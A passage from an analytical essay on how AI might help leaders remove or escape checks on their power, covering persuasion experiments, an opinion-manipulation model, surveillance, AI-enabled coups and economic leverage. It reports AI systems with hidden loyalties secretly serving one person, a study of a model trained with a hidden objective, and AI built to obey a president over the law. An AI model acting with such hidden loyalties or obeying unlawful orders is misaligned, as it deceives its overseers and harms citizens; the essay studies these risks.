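Researchers paid the participants in these experiments for their time, but voters can simply close the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) call this a critical bottleneck, since long conversations full of information persuade best and are probably the hardest to get people to have voluntarily. They cite preliminary work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, which compared chatbots with a three-minute video of a person explaining a pro-immigrant position.

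If an AI changed the vote of one in ten people who talked with it, and one voter in twenty talked with it, half a percent of the electorate would switch sides and the margin would shift by one percentage point. That would decide a very close referendum, but not most of those that presidents have held.

Ordinary campaign messages have even smaller effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 randomised experiments on American political advertisements. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. The experiments tested single advertisements in contests where voters already knew a good deal about the candidates. A government that built its arguments into the assistant people use for work, school and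 tax returns would have far more opportunities to persuade them, and no experiment has tested years of such exposure.

Opponents can use persuasive AI too. The 2025 project trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. An opposition party could afford to do the same, but voters might never encounter its AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies supplying the best systems could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that controlled the suppliers could do the same, and independent courts would be one of the few bodies that could stop it. Losing such checks could therefore help produce public opinion that later seems to justify the loss.

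AI can also leave citizens better informed. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking with AI increased people's political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI drafted statements for groups of people who disagreed. The groups preferred the AI's statements to those written by humans, and the AI's statements helped them converge on a position.

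AI might reduce the party loyalty that leads voters to forgive undemocratic leaders. In Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, 1,983 American partisans discussed an issue with a chatbot that spoke as a member of one party. When the chatbot spoke as a member of the opposing party but unexpectedly agreed with them, the gap between their warmth towards the two parties was about five points smaller on a 100-point scale than when it spoke as a like-minded member of their own party. This effect, like most of the others in the study, had disappeared a month later. People most liked talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, so companies have little commercial reason to offer the conversations that narrowed the gap.

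### What a ruler would want the public to think

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models how a ruler who could shift public opinion cheaply would choose where to shift it. In each period, the ruler wants one of two policies and needs a majority to carry it out. His preferred policy may change with circumstances. He can pay to shift opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. Opinion then stays where he leaves it.

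Let *p* be the share of the public that supports the first policy, H the value to the ruler of getting the policy he wants, and c(x) the cost of moving opinion by x. In the final period he does nothing if the majority already agrees with him. Otherwise he moves opinion exactly to one half, which the model treats as enough, unless the cost exceeds H. Before the final period he also has to think ahead. Kunievsky proves that his best choice, *p*′, always satisfies

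|*p*′ − ½| ≤ |*p* − ½|

The ruler therefore leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split. He never moves it towards agreement, even when the public agrees with him. An evenly divided public is useful to him because he can win a majority for either policy with little effort.

For example, suppose getting the policy he wants is worth 100 to a ruler, and moving public opinion costs 25 for 10 percentage points, 100 for 20 points and 225 for 30. Eighty per cent of the public supports the policy he wants this year, and there is an even chance he will want the other one next year. Reversing the majority next year would cost 225, more than the policy is worth. If he cut support to 70% now for 25, the remaining 20 points would still cost 100 next year, as much as the policy is worth, so he leaves opinion alone.

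If AI lowers those costs to 10, 40 and 90, waiting leaves him with an even chance of paying 90, for an expected cost of 45. If he moves support to 70% this year, he pays 10 now and has an even chance of paying another 40, for an expected cost of 30, so cheaper persuasion has given him a reason to undermine a majority that agrees with him.

The result changes when two rivals with opposite aims take turns in power. An evenly split public is then a risk for the current ruler, because the next one can win it over just as cheaply. At the original costs, a rival would not find it worthwhile to overturn a majority of 70% or more, so the current ruler may build a majority that large around a policy he expects to keep wanting. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". At the lower costs, deterring the rival would take a majority of about 82%. If moving opinion by 50 points cost less than 100, no majority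 would be safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of long rivalries, the public moves back towards an even split when persuasion costs are low.

The model bears on checks only indirectly. It assumes that majorities continue to decide policy and, in the case of two rivals, that each leaves office when his turn ends. A leader who escaped the courts and rigged elections could end that rivalry and rule alone, as in the model's first case. He would then no longer need a large majority to protect his policies from a successor. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the ruler moves it. In the experiments most of the change wore off within months, so a real ruler would have to keep paying for persuasion. Kunievsky uses "polarisation" to mean only that the public divides evenly on a question, whether or not the two sides dislike each other.

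### Surveillance and protest

A government does not need to persuade people who are unwilling to protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman studied how Chinese local governments used facial recognition, which lets the police identify people in a crowd from camera footage. They matched 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras for public security.

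It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later protest. Police buy more cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the cameras seem to cause unrest. To get round this, the study used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest regardless of local politics. Weather that favours protest led to less protest where authorities had already bought more of the technology. This suggests that the technology suppresses unrest, although the study does not show why any particular person stayed at home.

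This is evidence about acquiescence. People may stay off the streets because they support the government or because they fear it, and the contracts contain no information about their opinions. China also had no competitive national elections or independent courts before the cameras were installed. The study shows how AI might help a government that already faces no checks to stay that way, but it provides much less evidence about whether voters in a democracy would agree to remove checks on their government.

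*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same four economists, finds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Their imports of AI from the United States show no such pattern. The imports from China coincide with declines in the quality of institutions, but they may not be the cause, because a government that is weakening its courts may also want more surveillance.

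### Reading approval when people are afraid

People who are afraid to protest may also hide their real views from pollsters. The economist Timur Kuran named this behavior preference falsification and explained its wider effects in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Each person who hides her opposition makes other opponents think they are more alone than they are, which gives them a reason to hide theirs. A government can then seem popular for years and lose its apparent support very quickly once a few people speak out.

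A list experiment can estimate how many people are hiding their views. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other group sees the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the president". If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.7 means about 70% support him. If 90% say they support him when asked directly, about 20% of respondents appear to be pretending.

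With 1,000 people in each group, the method's estimate could easily be wrong by eight percentage points in either direction. If none of the statements applies to a respondent, he has to answer zero, which reveals that he does not support the president. Some people also undercount when the list is longer, which makes support look lower than it is.

The gap between what people say when asked directly and what list experiments find varies widely across authoritarian states. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only between 50% and 70% did so in list experiments. In Russia, *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used list experiments in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within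 ten points of the answers to direct questions. High approval under an authoritarian government can therefore be mostly sincere or substantially false, and the approval figure alone does not show which. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on support for Bukele, whose approval is about 88%.

AI surveillance would make such figures even harder to interpret. Suppose that approval rises from 70% to 90% after a government installs cameras and gives every citizen an AI assistant. The cameras may have reduced crime, which would be a good reason to approve. The assistant may have persuaded people, with true or false claims. Or another fifth of the population may have become afraid to say they disapprove. A list experiment can help reveal disapproval that people hide out of fear, but it still counts people the assistant has misled as supporters, because their support is sincere.

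The list also encourages honest answers only if people trust it. Someone who believes the state reads her messages and can identify her from her phone has little reason to trust a survey to keep her secret. She may include the president in her count to be safe, and the list experiment will then overstate his support as well. For this reason, Carter and colleagues treat their estimates of support as upper limits.

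Researchers would learn more by measuring opinion before the surveillance began and comparing places that adopted it at different times. They could also check whether approval still responds to bad news. If prices doubled and approval stayed at 90%, fear would be a more likely explanation for the high approval. But a government that controlled the AI might also control what people heard about prices.

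## How control of AI differs from earlier ways of removing limits

Leaders who removed the formal limits on their power still needed people to carry out their orders. Bukele's mass arrests required police officers, soldiers and prison guards, and Chávez needed judges willing to sit on his enlarged supreme court. Such people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist, and they expect something in return. Advanced AI could let a leader manage with fewer of them. This matters to citizens deciding whether to give up a check, because other people's reluctance to obey has been part of their protection against a leader who turns out badly.

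### Soldiers and officials

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in detail how this might happen. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, public administration and persuasion, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. They acknowledge that such AI was far beyond what existed when they published in April 2025.

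They point out that even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. With advanced AI, a leader could replace many of these people with systems that follow his instructions alone. One of their invented scenarios closely resembles the hypothetical president's request. A popular president announces that AI will do work throughout the executive branch. He wants the systems to put his directives first and only minimally check whether orders are legal. Some officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead. He may not yet intend to abuse the systems, but he has removed the people who might later have refused an unlawful order.

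Davidson and colleagues cite an American example of such a refusal. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. A third official carried out the order, so the prosecutor still lost his job. But the refusal alarmed the public and helped turn Congress against Nixon, and an AI system that obeyed at once would have given no such warning.

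The armed forces are the extreme case. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, which makes it very hard for a president to use them to violate it. He thinks current law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the commander-in-chief. This rule would not look sinister, because an elected president has a legitimate claim to command the army. It is harder to decide what the robots should do when the president and a court disagree about the law. Davidson and colleagues fear that a government at war, or afraid of one, would deploy the robots before anyone had decided.

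AI could also increase a leader's power without any robots. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff. Suppose a tax authority may audit anyone but has enough inspectors for only one return in a hundred. With AI, it could audit every prominent critic of the government without any change in the law. The legislature and courts would keep all their formal powers, and voters would have had no proposal to accept or reject.

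### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues also describe AI systems with hidden loyalties, which would appear to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. They think that person would most likely be an executive of a leading AI company, because executives have so much control over how their company builds its systems. A majority that strengthened a president it trusted might then really be strengthening whoever had corrupted the systems he relied on. The voters and the president might not know who was in charge, whereas voters in the bribery model of Acemoglu and colleagues know whom they are electing and what he cares about.

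Hidden loyalty is a more speculative danger than open loyalty to a leader. Davidson and colleagues concede that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, and that detection methods may improve. They cite an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Teams that could examine the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Inspectors may therefore be able to find hidden loyalties, but only if someone can force the owner to open its records.

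Even AI with no improper loyalties could benefit a leader if nobody else had AI as good. Davidson tells AXRP that executive aggrandisement usually involves a long period of manoeuvring between the executive and its opponents. A president with much better legal and political advice than the opposition would have an advantage at every step, and would win more elections and court cases, though he would still have to contest them.

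### Workers, taxpayers and the roots of democracy

Rulers also need people outside the state to keep working. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that gave up power because discontent had spread through so much of society. Soldiers can't run a country's ports, hospitals and power stations by themselves. Davidson says a government with sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refused to cooperate.

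This kind of dependence may have helped create democracy. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why rulers gave ordinary people the vote. Wars required large armies and heavy taxes, and rulers found it easier to raise both when they offered political rights in return. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around the time of a major war. Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain for more. Economic growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth.

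Automation could reverse each of these changes. Governments with automated weapons would need fewer soldiers, and companies with AI would need fewer educated workers. If most of the profits went to the owners of computing power and data, inequality would rise and the rich would have more to lose from elections. Von Knebel argues that AI might also help dictatorships plan their economies. The Soviet Union could not process enough information to do this well, but a future dictatorship with AI might.

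Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the argument further by describing what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He argues that the rich and powerful have always needed other people's work. Even a feudal lord relied on peasants to grow his food and a steward to manage his estate. A family that owned enough robots could produce its own food, clothes and buildings without workers. The family would also buy and sell little, so the state would struggle to tax it. Such families would have no material reason to support public schools, health care or the universal basic income that some people expect to replace wages.

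The history behind these arguments is open to dispute. Carvalho draws on research by Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that European elites shared power to prevent unrest. Von Knebel cites the same research but doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because heavily armed populations are not noticeably more likely to live in democracies. He also warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide many cases. India fits the economic explanation poorly, since it adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its people were poor and worked on the land. Even if rulers first shared power because they needed workers and soldiers, the parties, courts and habits that developed afterwards might outlast that need.

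Taxation also gives citizens leverage over their government. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Davidson and colleagues expect a similar effect if a state can raise most of its money from AI companies. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so the danger is probably greater where institutions are weak.

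Carvalho argues that if AI replaces workers, income tax revenue will fall just as more people need welfare, and the government will have to strike a deal with AI companies to fund it. This would give the companies influence over government spending. So AI revenue could make a ruler depend less on citizens and more on a few companies.

Elections could continue through all of this. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described to 80,000 Hours a future in which nobody in the United States has a job, candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters go along with it because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. These voters have acquiesced in their loss of power, and many may be happy with their lives, but they no longer have labour to withhold if the handouts stop.

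### What AI does to the bribery model

Acemoglu and colleagues did not apply their model of bribery to AI. The application that follows extends their reasoning, and nobody appears to have tested it.

In the model, the poor majority removes the checks on a president when the probability that the rich will organise and offer bribes, q, is above a certain threshold. In the earlier worked example the threshold was one half, so a rise in q from 40% to 60% would lead the poor to vote the checks away. AI could raise q, because a handful of very rich companies can organise more easily than thousands of landowners or factory owners. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital, and that this has intensified the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture,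 or bending regulation to serve the industry. Carvalho expects leading AI companies to spend their new wealth on lobbying, political patronage and persuasion.

But AI companies may have sources of power other than money. Carvalho suggests that they could punish organisations, and even whole countries, by denying them access to AI they had come to rely on. A threat to shut down the systems that run the tax office might work even on a president who was too expensive to bribe. So if voters abolished the legislature's checks to stop AI companies from bribing the president, the companies might still be able to coerce him.

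Economic growth from AI could also lower the threshold, but only while politicians care mostly about rents. In that case, the threshold is R*/(τ̄ȳ), the rents an unchecked president would take divided by the most tax the government can raise, which increases with taxable income.

The president in the earlier example who would keep 30 out of a budget of 40 had a threshold of 75%. If AI increased the budget to 60, the threshold would fall to 50%, but further growth would not lower it. Above 60, the president would insist on leaving the poor something even when he took a bribe, and the threshold would depend only on how he values money. Taxable income may also grow much less than the economy. Carvalho expects AI companies to use tax havens to reduce what they pay to governments outside the United States.

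In the version of the model where inequality matters, with the same figures as before, raising the rich group's share of income from 50% to 90% would lower the threshold from 0.525 to 0.345. A very unequal AI economy could therefore make the majority considerably more willing to remove checks.

All of these changes assume that the president still cares about the majority, which he would have less reason to do if he no longer needed ordinary people as soldiers, officials, workers or taxpayers.

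In the worked example with a budget of 40, if the president halved the weight he put on his supporters' income relative to his own money, the rents he took would quadruple from 10 to 40, the entire budget. Without checks, the poor would then have only the 30 they keep from their earnings after tax. With checks, they would have 70 if nobody bribed him and 30 if somebody did, so they would gain nothing by removing the checks, however likely bribery was. AI could thus make the companies look more threatening, which is the majority's reason for wanting a stronger president, while also making it unsafe to trust him with the extra power.

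### When voters cannot change their minds

The bribery model can't show how much voters lose if they regret removing checks and can't restore them, so here is a simple example with invented figures. Suppose voters care equally about each of the next ten terms of government. A term with checks is worth 0. Without checks, there is a 60% chance that the leader governs well in every term, which is worth 10 a term, and a 40% chance that he governs badly in every term, which is worth −20 a term.

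He governs well with probability 0.6, in which case voters gain 100 over the ten terms. This adds 60 to the expected value of removing the checks. He governs badly with probability 0.4. If voters can restore the checks after one bad term, they lose 20, which subtracts 8. The expected value is then 52, and removing the checks is a good bet. If they can never restore them, they lose 200, which subtracts 80, and the expected value is −20.

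| Terms before voters can remove a bad leader's powers | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 7 | 4 |
| 8 | −4 |
| Never | −20 |

Orbán's 16 years in power amount to four Hungarian terms. With these figures, voters would still have reason to take the risk even if they expected to need that long to remove a bad leader. The risk would stop being worth taking only if a bad leader's rule were close to permanent.

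Voters also need to trust a leader more if they can't later restore the checks they remove. If they could restore them after one term, removing them would be worth the risk even if voters thought the leader was 80% likely to govern badly, but if they could never restore them, they should refuse once that probability rose above one third. AI could free a leader from needing his voters, which would make him harder to remove and give him less reason to govern well.

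AI might also make good government better. If each good term were worth 14 instead of 10, voters would come out slightly ahead on average even if the decision were permanent. But the higher value should include only benefits that the government could not deliver with the checks in place. Shorter hospital queues, for example, should not count if AI could shorten them just as well while the courts kept their powers.

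### Reasons to expect a smaller change

Most of these arguments require AI that can replace people across much of the state and the economy, which may take a long time or never happen. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time of the interview. The 2026 preprint finds that current models differ widely on which jobs and industries are most vulnerable to AI. Even a highly automated state would need people to repair its machines and supply its data centres with electricity. It would rely on fewer people than a state does now, but each would be harder to do without.

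However, a leader doesn't have to replace everyone. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. Gradual automation might also suit a leader trying to expand his power, because each step would look like an ordinary efficiency measure. But it would also give legislatures time to write rules, and voters more chances to vote him out before he stopped needing their support.

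AI might also spread so widely that no leader or company had much of an advantage. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and which matched leading American systems at lower cost. Carvalho thought this made a future of cheap, widely available AI much more likely. Companies would then struggle to threaten anyone by withholding AI, and opposition parties could afford advice as good as the president's. According to Davidson and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling to about a third each year, so poorer developers could often match a leading system within a year or two.

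They reply that even a few months' lead could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development. Carvalho worries instead that cheap AI would replace workers just as well as expensive AI, even though it would weaken the leading companies. Wide access therefore helps the opposition compete with the president, but it doesn't restore the leverage citizens get from being needed.

Legislatures and courts can use AI too. An auditor could check all of a tax office's decisions instead of a small sample, and a legislative committee with few staff could read every government contract. Government AI might also obey the law more reliably than officials do, since software has no career or pension to protect. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law, and legislatures to have enough technical expertise to oversee AI projects. They admit it is hard to say what such a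 system should do when the law is unclear or authorities disagree about it.

These uses of AI make it easier to discover an abuse, but someone still has to stop it. A court can order the president to hand over the records of his AI systems, but it depends on officials or police to enforce the order. If those enforcers are AI systems that obey the president, the court may know exactly what he has done and be unable to stop him. Legislatures and courts will therefore benefit most from AI if they obtain it while people who respect their decisions still run the executive.

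Companies can also refuse to cooperate, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for the AI they buy. The Pentagon's response in 2026 suggests that this protects citizens less than the researchers hoped, because a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another. The researchers also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several independent companies, so that no single company can corrupt all the systems. This is sensible protection against hidden loyalties, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace any company that refuses. Refusals would be more effective if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, either by choice or because the law required it.

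Officials also have some control, since they help choose the AI systems and teach them the work. They have the most influence before the systems can replace them. Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will agree on limits early, while none of them knows who would end up in control. A president who already commands the systems has much less reason to agree.

Even without AI, earlier leaders were often very hard to remove, as Maduro was after Venezuela's 2024 election. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study by Boese and colleagues, which found that only a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they have begun to move towards autocracy. Suppose that voters in the ten-term example had a one-in-five chance of restoring the checks after one bad term, and otherwise could never restore them. The expected value of removing the checks would be −5.6. If AI eliminated the remaining chance of restoring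 them, the expected value would fall to −20, but voters ought to keep the checks in either case.

The one-in-five figure may be too pessimistic for this purpose, because a democracy that breaks down can recover. In August 2025 Davidson told AXRP that Hungary might be the best recent example of a democracy gradually losing its checks and balances, but Hungarians voted Orbán out eight months later.

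Davidson argues that AI could still let a leader manage with a smaller coalition. Leaders who rule through other people have to hold a broad coalition together and give their supporters reasons they can believe, which limits how openly they can grab power. Orbán could not have been certain that soldiers and officials would keep him in office if he refused to leave, though Maduro had more reason to expect it. AI that was certain to obey could remove that doubt for any leader, so it would make the greatest difference in countries where soldiers and police might still refuse orders.

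### Winning consent and ruling without it

Several of these changes would help a leader persuade citizens to remove the checks on his power. Better services would make him more popular, and an advantage in political advice and persuasion would help him make his case. Very rich AI companies would give him an enemy that seemed to justify a stronger president. Carvalho adds that people may willingly hand power to political and technical elites because the pace of change overwhelms them, though he offers no evidence. Leaders have long used improvements in daily life, propaganda and hostility to the rich to win votes. AI might make these methods more effective, but a leader who relied on them would still need a majority, and his opponents could compete for it.

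Loyal soldiers and officials, revenue that doesn't depend on people's wages, and an economy that needs few workers would help him mainly after he had lost that majority. Surveillance would also help him mainly then, by making protest more dangerous. None of these gives citizens a reason to agree to weaker checks. If they foresaw these changes, they would have a strong reason to refuse, because they might never be able to reverse their decision.

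Voters may have to decide before that danger is visible. A leader is most likely to ask for their consent while he still needs people to run the state, when the proposal may look no more dangerous than those that Venezuelans, Ecuadorians and Bolivians approved. A vote to let the president dismiss the inspectors who examine the tax office's software might seem minor. Ten years later, the same software might be doing most of the work of the tax office and the police, with nobody left who has the authority to find out whose instructions it follows.
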